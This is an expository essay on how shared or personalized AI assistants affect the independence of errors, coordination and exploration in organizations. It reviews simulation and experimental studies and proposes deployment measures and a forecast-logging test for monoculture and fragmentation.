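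A team can keep different opinions without splitting into camps. In *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran 991 simulations of online societies, each made up of a hundred AI agents with assigned personalities. Societies with more varied personalities had a wider spread of opinions, yet their members were less segregated into like-minded groups. Societies with more contact between agents who disagreed also gave more accurate collective answers. The agents were language models, not people, and the societies also differed in their mix of personalities, so something other than contact may explain the difference in accuracy. Still, the study doesn't support the idea that a company has to divide its staff to keep their judgments diverse.

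Checking depends even more on independent errors, because only one reviewer needs to notice a mistake. The two contract reviewers in the earlier example each miss 20% of mistakes, so if they work independently, both miss only 4%. Suppose an assistant misses 10%. If both reviewers rely entirely on it, they will both miss the same 10%, even though each now misses half as many mistakes as before. If only one relies on it, both will miss only 2%, provided that the assistant's misses are independent of the other reviewer's.

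Personalization adds a danger when a contract's author checks it with her own assistant. An assistant that remembers why she wrote a clause may accept the assumption behind it and repeat her own reading back to her. Two reviewers with different personalized assistants are less of a concern, because although they may disagree about what a clause means, that disagreement is useful in a review.

### Coordination and scattered facts

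People who coordinate their work need to act on the same assumptions, so a shared answer is useful even when it is slightly wrong. If the factory, the sales team and the lawyers all plan for a launch on 8 June, they can probably cope when it happens two weeks later. If each plans for a different date, the company may advertise the product before it is available.

The earlier calculation can include this. Suppose that a squared gap between two colleagues costs the company c times as much as the same squared error in the group's average. The best reliance weight is then

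(0.28 + 1.6c) / (0.58 + 1.6c)

If gaps do no harm, the best weight for the group to put on the shared assistant is 0.48, as before. It rises to 0.77, the weight each person would choose anyway, when c is 0.45, and to 0.92 when c is 2. Individual and group interests therefore align when a team needs a moderate amount of coordination. If it needs more, people will rely on a shared assistant too little.

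This holds only if the assistants give everyone the same answer. Personalized assistants can leave gaps in place no matter how much people rely on them, so fragmentation is the larger risk here. Monoculture still matters when the shared premise is badly wrong, for example if the whole company plans around an approval that never comes. But when any single mistake would ruin the result, people do better if they all make the same errors, as the earlier comparison of shared and independent errors showed.

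Scattered facts create a different problem, because the right answer may not be in the base model or known to most people. Suppose only the lawyer knows that a new rule will delay approval by 20 weeks. If ten unaided colleagues average their forecasts, her knowledge moves the average by 2 weeks. If all ten, including her, give the assistant's forecast a weight of 0.77, her knowledge moves the average by less than half a week. If she tells the others and they believe her, they can all add the full 20 weeks to their forecasts.

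A better base model can't supply such a fact, so the larger risk is that people consult assistants privately and never have the conversation in which she would have mentioned it. Using an assistant within a discussion can help. Córdova and colleagues found that an AI that managed the conversation helped more groups agree on the best candidate. Monoculture is a smaller risk here, but it can make the problem worse if everyone gets the same recommendation before they meet.

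### Search and the organization's code

A company looking for a new product or way of working needs people to try different things and then find out what worked. *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) distinguishes exploration, which is trying new possibilities, from exploitation, which is making better use of known ones. Exploitation usually brings benefits sooner and more reliably, so organizations that learn from experience tend to do too much of it.

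March simulated an organization of 50 people with a "code" of accepted beliefs, rules and procedures. Reality consisted of 30 facts, each either 1 or −1. People started with random beliefs, and the code started with none. In each round, people adopted the code's beliefs with some probability, while the code moved towards the majority view among the people whose beliefs matched reality better than the code did. Eventually everyone agreed with the code, whether or not it was right, and learning stopped.

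The organization ended up knowing the most when the code learned quickly from people and people learned slowly from the code. The code was more accurate than the average person, so each person gained by adopting its beliefs quickly. But the code could learn only from people whose beliefs differed from its own, and people who learned quickly soon shared its beliefs.

A mix of fast and slow learners did better than a group in which everyone learned at the same average speed. Most of the improvement came from the slow learners, but the fast learners got most of the benefit. March points out that people have no obvious incentive to learn slowly when others learn quickly. The ten forecasters have the same problem when they choose how much to rely on the assistant.

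Newcomers could serve the same purpose as slow learners. When people learned quickly, a moderate amount of staff turnover improved the code, even though recruits knew less on average than the people they replaced. The code already contained most of what experienced staff knew, but recruits occasionally knew something it lacked. Turnover mattered most when reality changed. When each fact had a 2% chance of flipping in every round, the knowledge of an organization with no turnover improved for a while, then declined until it was no better than chance. Replacing a tenth of the staff in each round kept the organization's knowledge at a moderate level.

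An assistant with shared memory is much like March's code, because it stores what the company has decided and passes it on to everyone. A new employee who consults the assistant about everything will adopt the company's beliefs quickly, so colleagues will have less time to learn what she knew before she joined.

An AI assistant differs from the organizational code in March's model, though. Its base model starts with a great deal of knowledge. If it never learns from the company's staff, slow learners can't improve it, so the argument for keeping them is weaker. March's simulation could also identify people whose beliefs were more accurate than the code's, while a company may need months to find out whether the person who ignored the assistant was right.

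### Why slower sharing can help

The speed at which people copy each other matters most when a problem has several decent solutions that are hard to improve step by step. Suppose the device company has to choose whom to sell to and how to build the product, with these expected profits in millions:

| | Sturdy, expensive device | Light, cheap device |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 6 | 3 |
| Patients at home | 2 | 9 |

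A team that starts with the sturdy hospital device will reject changing only the customer or only the design, because either change alone lowers the profit. It will find the best plan only if somebody starts elsewhere or changes both at once, so it will miss that plan if everyone copies the hospital plan after the first meeting.

In *The Parable of the Hare and the Tortoise*, Lazer and Friedman simulated people who copied more successful colleagues while working on complex problems. When information spread quickly, the group did better in the short run and worse in the long run. Slower networks gave people time to explore before they all adopted the same solution.

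Zollman found a similar effect in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* when evidence was misleading. In one example, four medical researchers put the chance that a new treatment is better than the old one at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. The new treatment is in fact better. The two who put the chance above 50% test it, and by bad luck both get results that count slightly against it.

When all four see both results, even the most optimistic researcher's estimate falls to 46%. Nobody tests the new treatment again, and work on the old one provides no evidence about it, so they never discover their mistake. If the optimist had seen only her own result, her estimate would have been about 56%, and she would have kept testing the new treatment. In simulations, groups in which each researcher saw only two neighbors' results took longer to settle on a treatment, but were more likely to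 choose the better one, than groups in which everyone saw every result.

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) reran Zollman's simulations with other numbers and found that limited contact helped only when learning was very hard. The simulations therefore don't show that companies should make their employees talk less. In Zollman's version, the old treatment worked 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. When the new one worked 51% of the time, limited contact raised a six-person group's chance of success by only about 2 percentage points, and at 53% the benefit was gone.

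Sharing less could also make researchers much slower to choose. With the original success rates and 100 researchers, those who shared everything chose the better treatment 99.1% of the time and took 20 rounds on average. Those who saw only two neighbors' results always chose it, but took 1,977 rounds.

Rosenstock and colleagues still agree that a group benefits when its members disagree for a while. They recommend preserving that disagreement in other ways, such as having people keep testing an option that currently looks worse. In an office, this would mean asking one person to develop the home device for another month while able to see everyone's results.

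*Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* (Smaldino, Moser and colleagues, 2023) argues that slow learning, sparse networks and mixed search methods all help groups solve problems by keeping different solutions under consideration for longer. The variety has to be temporary, because a group that never agrees can't act on what it finds. The principle assumes that people have the same goals and can recognize a better solution. For simple problems, which one person can solve by trial and error, sharing the answer immediately works best.

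Experiments with people have had mixed results. In a game about combining ingredients into medicines, more than half of the partly connected groups got past the limits set by their early discoveries, but none of the groups in which everybody saw everything did. A large study of another complex task found the opposite, because people who could see everyone's solutions still tried different ones. In a related study, people used what they knew about their neighbors' solutions to avoid repeating them.

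Ten colleagues who brainstorm separately with private assistants do not see one another's work. In the simulations, this separation would help them explore. But if the assistants share a base model and give similar suggestions, the team loses the variety that separation should bring, as well as the chance to build on each other's discoveries.

Differences between departments can be more useful. *Clustering knowledge and dispersing abilities enhances collective problem solving in a network* (Gomez and Lazer, 2019) found in simulations that mixing people with different abilities while keeping people with similar knowledge together helped, because this preserved variety across the whole network. Shared memory that differs between engineering and sales might help the search for solutions in a similar way, but it would be a nuisance when the two departments had to agree on a date.

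### Average quality and the chance of being best

The earlier example of ten people with only three ideas showed that a company's best idea can get worse while its typical idea improves. Competition is another reason to value variety. March showed that an organization competing to come first gains from variability as well as from a higher average, and that variability matters more the more rivals it has.

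Suppose rival companies' products vary in quality with a standard deviation of 1. An assistant raises the average quality of one company's products by 0.5 but halves their standard deviation. Against one rival, the company's chance of having the better product rises from 50% to 67%. Against ten rivals, its chance of having the best product falls from 9.1% to 8.4%. The assistant has mostly removed failures, but it has also removed some of the rare successes that would have beaten every rival. The company should accept that trade for work such as payroll or safety inspections, where consistency matters more than an occasional exceptional result.

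### Whether diversity beats ability

The strongest claim for variety in search comes from Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. They simulated problem solvers looking for the highest value among 2,000 points on a circle. Each solver had three step sizes between 1 and 20, moved whenever a step led to a higher value, and stopped when none did. The next solver continued from there. A team of ten chosen at random from the 6,840 possible solvers beat a team of the ten best individuals.

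Their explanation was that the best solvers resembled one another and so got stuck in the same places. They used "diversity" to mean differences in how people think about and attack a problem, not necessarily differences in race, gender or age, as the University of Michigan's *Diverse group is the best solution for problem-solving tasks* explains. They also gave a mathematical theorem, which Page later said showed that "diversity trumps ability".

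In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, the mathematician Abigail Thompson rejects both the theorem and the interpretation of the simulation. She shows that the theorem is wrong as originally stated and nearly trivial once corrected. The theorem assumes that no solver can always find the best solution alone, that all of them together always can, and that extra copies of one solver add nothing. In the proof, the random team is so large that it almost certainly includes every kind of solver, while the team of the "best" consists of copies of a single one, so under those assumptions the random team has to win. The proof also doesn't apply to the simulation, where the teams have only ten members.

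Thompson reproduced the simulation's result but disputes that diversity caused it. In one run, the random team scored 131 out of a possible 135 on Hong and Page's measure of diversity, compared with 120 for the team of the best individuals. If diversity explained the random team's success, teams with the maximum score should have done better still, but they did worse than the median of 200 random teams. Thompson concludes that the simulation illustrates the benefits of randomness, which computer scientists have long used to improve search methods.

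Hong and Page's defenders make a more modest claim. Mayo-Wilson, in *Comments on "Expertise versus Diversity across Epistemic Landscapes"*, compares choosing a problem-solving team with choosing a relay team, where the coach should obviously pick the fastest runners. In his view, Hong and Page show that picking the best individuals isn't by definition right for every kind of team, because it fails in at least one model of problem solving. This claim holds despite Thompson's criticism of the theorem, since one example is enough to support it, but it doesn't tell a manager whom to hire.

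Another reply specifies when the effect should occur. According to *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?*, random groups tend to search in more varied ways than groups of experts when the problem has many misleading peaks and there are many possible ways to search, so their members are less likely to get stuck in the same place at the same time. However, *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* replicated Hong and Page's models and found that they give no reliable evidence of when diversity beats ability, though it accepts that this may sometimes happen.

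Thompson's objection about copies applies less to AI assistants than to people. She points out that ten copies of one algorithm would paint the same wall of a house ten times, while ten humans probably wouldn't. Ten sessions with the same base model are much more like her copies than ten employees are, though the sessions are not identical. If one session gets stuck on the hospital device, nine more may well get stuck there too. A colleague who thinks differently then helps the search more than another session would, provided she knows enough about the problem to suggest something better.

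## Ways of deploying assistants that keep useful diversity

A company usually can't change the base model behind its assistants. But it can decide when employees consult them, how many models it pays for, how it combines people's answers with a model's, and what information the assistants store. Some of these choices reduce shared errors, while others preserve the premises employees share. Each requires time, money or some loss of privacy.

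### Judging before consulting

The easiest protection against shared errors is for people to write down an answer before they ask the assistant. Writing an answer down doesn't by itself stop people from abandoning it. The students in Jones and colleagues' experiments answered every question first, and many still switched when a model argued for a wrong answer. The benefit comes from keeping and combining the first answers, which show what each person thought before the model influenced anyone.

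Keeping the original forecasts also lets the company decide how much weight to give the assistant's forecast. In the earlier calculation, the weight that was best for each person was too high for the group. A company can avoid this by averaging the original forecasts, then combining that average with the assistant's forecast, using the weight that is best for the group. Employees can still rely on the assistant as heavily as they like in their own work.

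*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tested a procedure for yes-or-no decisions in which one person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer decides. The result is the same as a majority vote among the two people and the AI. If people are right 70% of the time, the AI is right 80% of the time and all errors are independent, the procedure is right 83% of the time and needs the second person in 38% of cases.

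Berger and colleagues simulated the procedure on ten existing datasets of more than 41,000 human decisions in total, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. In all ten, the procedure was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, and the overall difference was 4.45 percentage points. The two methods differed in how they resolved disagreements.

| When the first person and the AI disagreed | People who received the AI's advice | A second person who judged independently |
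|---|---|---|
| The AI was right | 34% switched to the AI's answer | 71% agreed with the AI |
| The AI was wrong | 80% kept their own correct answer | 47% gave the correct answer |

The independent second person kept more of the AI's correct answers but also more of its mistakes. Because the AI was right 77% of the time, the gains outweighed the losses. When the AI was wrong, though, the procedure was about 12 points less accurate than ordinary advice, which should worry a company that mainly fears a rare and expensive mistake.

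The procedure needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task. Some of its advantage presumably comes from that extra person, because ordinary advice involved only one person. When Berger and colleagues drew the second person from the least accurate third of participants, the results were worse than with ordinary advice. A company could therefore reserve the second person's role for its most experienced staff.

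Early records can also show that nobody knows the answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports an experiment with more than 800 people in which AI advice reduced the share of responses that withheld judgment by about 30 percentage points. The advice also reduced the share of correct answers, by 17 points when nothing was at stake and by 11 points when something was. A manager who collects only the answers people give after consulting an assistant might never learn that most of the team did not know when the regulator would decide.

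If each person adds a line about how they interpreted the question, the records also help reduce fragmentation. On the launch team, the engineer would have written "software finished" and the lawyer "first approval", and their manager could have noticed the mismatch that Monday.

For creative work, the equivalent is to plan before asking for a draft. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, passed stories through a chain of planning, drafting and two rounds of review and revision. In the mixed chains, people took one of these roles and GPT-4 Turbo took the others. The researchers scored diversity as 1 minus a story's average similarity to others written from the same prompt.

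| Who did the work | Diversity |
|---|---|
| People only | 0.53 |
| AI, with people revising | 0.40 |
| AI, with people planning | 0.36 |
| AI, with people drafting | 0.28 |
| AI, with people reviewing | 0.21 |
| AI only | 0.19 |

Stories with a human plan kept much of their variety through the later AI steps, and readers rated them about as creative as the all-AI stories. Human revision added slightly more variety, but those stories had the lowest creativity ratings of the chains that mixed human and AI steps. Human review made no detectable difference to variety. A company that has AI write its drafts and asks employees to comment on them is therefore giving people the role that adds the least variety. The model was old, and stories with human plans were still far less varied than stories people wrote alone.

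### Using several models

Asking the same model again adds almost no diversity. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on whether to approve or reject items such as computer programs, mathematical solutions and factual claims. They measured latent correlation, the correlation between hidden scores that they assume underlie the votes. The median was 1.00 when they sampled one model repeatedly, and the average was about 0.6 for freely downloadable models from different families.

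A latent correlation is higher than the correlation between the errors themselves. For two models that are each right 80% of the time, a latent correlation of 0.6 corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.37, close to the 0.39 that Kohli measured. By the formula for averages, two such models are equivalent to 1.5 independent judges, three to 1.7 and five to 2.0, and no number of them is equivalent to more than 2.7. Each added model contributes less than the one before. After adjusting for ability, Li and Hai found no clear sign that models from the same family shared more errors than models from different families, so adding a model from a second provider may not help more than adding another from the same provider.

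*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) distinguishes mistakes caused by chance in training from mistakes caused by the data. Training again on the same data can fix the first kind but not the second. Suppose one example in a thousand concerns an unusual type of medical device. A set of 1,000 examples has a 37% chance of containing none, and then every model trained on it may misjudge that device. With 5,000 examples, the chance falls to under 1%. Providers train on overlapping text, so a lawyer who has read a new rule may add more independence than a model from another provider would.

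A company can benefit from splitting a team between two models. In the earlier example with a reliance weight of 0.5, the squared error of ten people's average was 0.32 with one shared model and 0.19 with ten different ones. If five people use one model and five use another, the error is about 0.25, which achieves more than half of the improvement from using ten models. But the company then has to pay for and secure two products, and colleagues lose some of their common starting point.

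The alternative is to show each person several models' answers. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) asked 348 people to make predictions, such as whether a defendant would reoffend, before and after seeing advice from AIs that were each right 70% of the time. People with a small panel of AIs were more accurate than people with one, but a larger panel didn't improve accuracy further. Participants relied too heavily on panels that agreed. A single dissenting AI reduced this overreliance, but wide disagreement confused people. The researchers chose simple prediction models that differed from one another, so a panel of commercial assistants might disagree less often.

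Disagreement doesn't mean that a panel has failed. In *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) calculate how often users would see a split, with at least two advisers on each side, if the advisers were independent and equally accurate. For K advisers who are each right with probability p and wrong with probability q, the chance of a split is

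1 − p^(K−1)(Kq + p) − q^(K−1)(Kp + q)

The two subtracted terms are the chances that all the advisers, or all but one, give the right answer or the wrong one. With 20 advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, yet users will see a split 61% of the time. If advisers are less than 80% accurate, a split becomes more likely than a correct majority as the number of advisers grows. At 70%, this happens with 14 advisers. If those 14 split 8–6, the majority still has an 85% chance of being right.

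The calculation is useful as a baseline because it assumes independence, which real models lack. If a panel splits much less often than the calculation predicts, and easy questions or unequal accuracy don't explain the shortfall, its members probably share errors. Sasahara and colleagues call this shortfall a "dissent deficit".

*Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues, 2026) studied open-ended work by comparing people who wrote essays alone, with either Claude or ChatGPT, or with both. When people had both, each assistant had a different job. For example, one raised counterarguments while the other checked logic and evidence. The average similarity between writers' ideas was 0.735 without AI, 0.748 with one assistant and 0.737 with two. Using one assistant or two improved the essays by a similar amount, but more people felt overwhelmed or confused with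 two.

The difference between one assistant and two narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.065). The two assistants also differed in model and role, so we can't tell from the experiment which preserved the variety. Wenger and Kenett found that ideas from different companies' models were much alike, which suggests the roles mattered more. If so, a company could get a similar benefit by giving one model several roles.

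### How many models must agree

A company that lets a panel of models approve or reject things has to decide how many approvals are enough. Suppose three models each approve 80% of good proposals and 20% of bad ones. Approving a bad proposal costs 10, and rejecting a good one costs 1. These are the results for 100 good and 100 bad proposals:

| Rule | Good proposals rejected | Bad proposals approved | Total cost |
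|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, independent errors | 10 | 10 | 114 |
| All three, independent errors | 49 | 1 | 57 |
| Either rule, fully shared errors | 20 | 20 | 220 |

Requiring unanimous approval halves the loss from errors when the models err independently, but it gives no protection when they share every error. Li and Hai show that unanimous approval can become weaker evidence of quality when the models' errors are more correlated on bad proposals than on good ones.

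They also tested whether a company could choose better rules from past data. They estimated the models' error rates and correlations on half of the items and applied the resulting rules to the other half. Rules that accounted for both costs and correlations reduced losses by 15.7% compared with majority voting. About four fifths of that reduction came from accounting for costs, so a company can get most of the benefit before it measures any correlations.

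### Combining human and AI judgments

People are often less accurate than models, but their mistakes are less alike. *Wisdom from Diversity* (Abels and Lenaerts, 2025) tested whether groups of people and models could benefit from both the models' accuracy and the variety in people's mistakes. People and 18 language models judged whether news headlines were real or researchers had altered them, for example by swapping men and women. The average person was right 55% of the time, the average model 61% and the best model, GPT-4o, 72%.

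They measured the similarity of errors with the Q-statistic:

Q = (ad − bc) / (ad + bc)

Here a is the number of headlines both judges get right, d is the number both get wrong, and b and c are the numbers only one of them gets right. If two models get the same 50 headlines right and the same 30 wrong, and each gets 10 right that the other gets wrong, their Q is 0.88. The average Q was 0.86 between models, 0.39 between people and 0.55 in mixed groups.

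The table shows the accuracy of groups of eight under two methods. One took a simple average. The other weighted each member differently on each topic, using weights learned from headlines with known answers.

| Group | Simple average | Learned weights by topic |
|---|---|---|
| People | 61.1% | 74.9% |
| Random models | 65.2% | 70.1% |
| Strongest models | 65.4% | 75.2% |
| People and random models | 64.1% | 77.7% |
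| People and strongest models | 67.8% | 81.3% |

Simply combining people and models achieved little, and GPT-4o alone beat every simple average. The mixed groups did best when the method accounted for who was reliable on which topic. Most of the models rated good news about white people as more believable than good news about Black people. Averaging the models left this bias in place, but these mixed groups largely removed it.

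This approach requires a record of past judgments with known outcomes, which few companies keep. The evidence comes from one set of headlines and from models that are now old. Better models may leave people with less to add, except where people have information that the models lack. The human participants also made their judgments without AI. If colleagues consult the assistant first, their errors will resemble the model's and the mixed group will lose its advantage.

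### Building in dissent

Some systems deliberately add disagreement to a discussion. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested two such systems with 24 groups. Each group had three "seniors" and one "junior", whom the researchers had steered towards a different option. In one version, an AI regularly posted its own counterarguments to the emerging consensus. In the other, juniors could also send the AI a private message, which it rephrased and posted as if the objection were its own.

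Counterarguments from the AI made juniors more satisfied with the process and the outcome. Having the AI relay the juniors' own objections had the opposite effect. Their average rating of psychological safety (how safe they felt speaking up) fell from 4.25 without AI to 3.17, and they felt more marginalized. Several seniors said they took the messages less seriously because an AI had written them. Juniors who use such a system give up credit for their objections and still risk having them ignored.

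Final decisions matched the seniors' preferences about 80% of the time, and the tasks had no correct answer, so the experiment doesn't show that dissent improved decisions. An AI critic also has the blind spots of its base model. It can flag that the June date may be too optimistic, but it can't flag a new rule that neither it nor its users know about. It may work best by prompting people to raise their own objections, much like the facilitators that drew out private facts in group discussions.

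Other tools try to show users that an idea is common before they adopt it. *Seeing the Hivemind* (Khan and Wester, 2026) presents one that asks a model the same question 12 times and plots the answers on a map, marking where they cluster. Users can then move a slider to get less typical text. The tool does this partly by subtracting a smaller model's word scores from a larger one's, which suppresses words that score highly in both. At the stronger setting, texts were 85% to 167% further from the typical answer than the model's ordinary output, depending on the task, but they also strayed somewhat further from the request.

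Sixteen regular AI users rated these texts as more useful and more coherent than ordinary ones. But before anyone explained the map, six of them thought the yellow zone marked the best answers, and only four understood that it marked common ones. A company that used such a map without clear labels could push people towards the common ideas it wanted them to avoid.

The slider requires access to a model's word probabilities, which a company that rents a closed model often doesn't have. Anyone can do a rougher version by asking the same question in several fresh chats and setting aside the ideas that keep coming up. This takes a few minutes, so people may need an incentive, such as the originality bonus that restored some variety in Jo and Raghavan's experiment.

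### Dividing the assistant's memory

The measures so far mainly address shared errors. To prevent fragmentation and belief bubbles, a company can divide what its assistants remember into three parts:

| Kind of memory | Example | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Facts and decisions | "Launch means first approval. The board agreed on this on 3 March." | A shared record, with a source and date |
| Working preferences | "Prefers short answers with figures." | The user's own memory |
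| Opinions | "Thinks a June launch is realistic." | The user's own memory, which the assistant ignores when it answers factual questions |

When the engineer asks how long approval takes, the assistant would consult the shared record and its other sources but not her views on June. It could still use her preferences to decide how to present the answer, and her opinions when she wants help arguing for them.

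No experiment has tested this whole arrangement, though the results of Bensal and colleagues and of Kelley and Riedl suggest that storing a user's opinions is riskier than storing other facts about them. The difficult step is sorting the notes, because "Regulators are slow" could be a fact, an opinion or a complaint. A system that files it as a fact will repeat it to everyone. A shared record therefore needs people who can correct it, as they can with the channel notes in Claude Tag.

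A record of decisions still leaves out the questions and assumptions behind them. MIT's Media Lab has built a prototype called InquiryBits that shows colleagues limited traces of one another's AI conversations. In *Workplace AI has a visibility problem. Here's how to fix it*, Wong reports that 80 professionals in a study were broadly willing to share such traces within bounded groups, but less comfortable as the audience widened. Wong argues that colleagues need enough context to evaluate the reasoning and challenge the result, but rarely need every prompt.

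*Generative AI in Knowledge Work* (2025) describes a similar limit. Of 16 participants who tried a shared AI workspace, 15 thought sharing its results would help teamwork, but one would have shared them only within the product team, not with marketing or sales. Sharing that narrowly might not prevent misunderstandings between departments, such as the launch team's.

People have good reasons to be careful about sharing their questions, because the questions can reveal what they don't know, which colleague they disagree with or that they are looking for another job. *CHOIR* (2025), a chatbot that manages shared knowledge for university research labs, lets users decide after each answer whether to post the exchange to a public channel or send it to chosen members. They can do either anonymously, appearing as "A team member". Anonymity protects newcomers who fear looking ignorant, though a small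 team may guess who asked. It also prevents colleagues from learning who needs to know what. Sharing by choice seems a better default than automatic sharing, because employees who expect their manager to read everything may move their real questions to a private account.

### A measurement an organization could run

A company can find out whether it has a fragmentation or a monoculture problem by logging forecasts on questions that will have a numerical answer within a few weeks, such as how many days a supplier will take to deliver. Everyone privately writes a forecast for each question, and later writes a second one. Before the second forecast, they consult the assistant on a random half of the questions and think again without AI on the rest. This separates the assistant's effect from the benefit of a second look.

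To compare different kinds of questions, the company divides each error by the typical error for that kind. It then calculates two numbers from the second forecasts in each half, which are the average squared error of individuals (v) and the average squared error of the group's mean forecast (G). For a team of n people, the error correlation is

ρ = (nG/v − 1) / (n − 1)

This formula rearranges the earlier one for averages. In the example where the assistant made ten individuals better but their group worse, v is 1 and G is 0.28 without the assistant, which gives a correlation of 0.2. With the assistant, v is 0.5 and G is 0.41, which gives a correlation of 0.8.

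Group errors vary a lot from question to question, so the test needs many questions. If errors roughly follow a bell curve, a difference between 0.28 and 0.41 is about twice its standard error (its typical variation by chance) with 120 questions in each half. At six questions a week, all 240 take 40 weeks. Using the first forecasts can shorten the test, because they show how hard each question was before anyone consulted the assistant.

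Teams that vote on yes-or-no questions can also count how often they split, with at least two people on each side. By Sasahara and colleagues' formula, ten independent people who are each right 70% of the time should split on about 85% of questions. If the assistant raises their accuracy to 80%, they should split on 62%. If a team splits on most questions without the assistant but on only 20% of similar questions with it, its members' judgments have probably become less independent as well as more accurate.

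Agreement on premises needs a separate check. Once a month, each member could privately answer a few questions about a current project, such as what counts as the launch, which country comes first and who makes the final decision. The team could then calculate the share of pairs who gave the same answer. Suppose four of the ten colleagues think "launch" means finished software, three think it means stock in twelve countries and three think it means the first approval. Only 12 of the 45 pairs agree, or 27%, even though all ten colleagues agree that the launch will be on 1 June. A person who knows the project should compare the answers, because an assistant might treat different meanings as the same.

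If G rises while v falls, the company should combine people's first forecasts or split the team between models. If agreement on premises falls, the company needs a better shared record or more conversation. It should also promise not to use the log to judge individual employees. Otherwise, people will have a reason to ask the assistant before writing their "unaided" forecasts, and the log will no longer record what they think without it.
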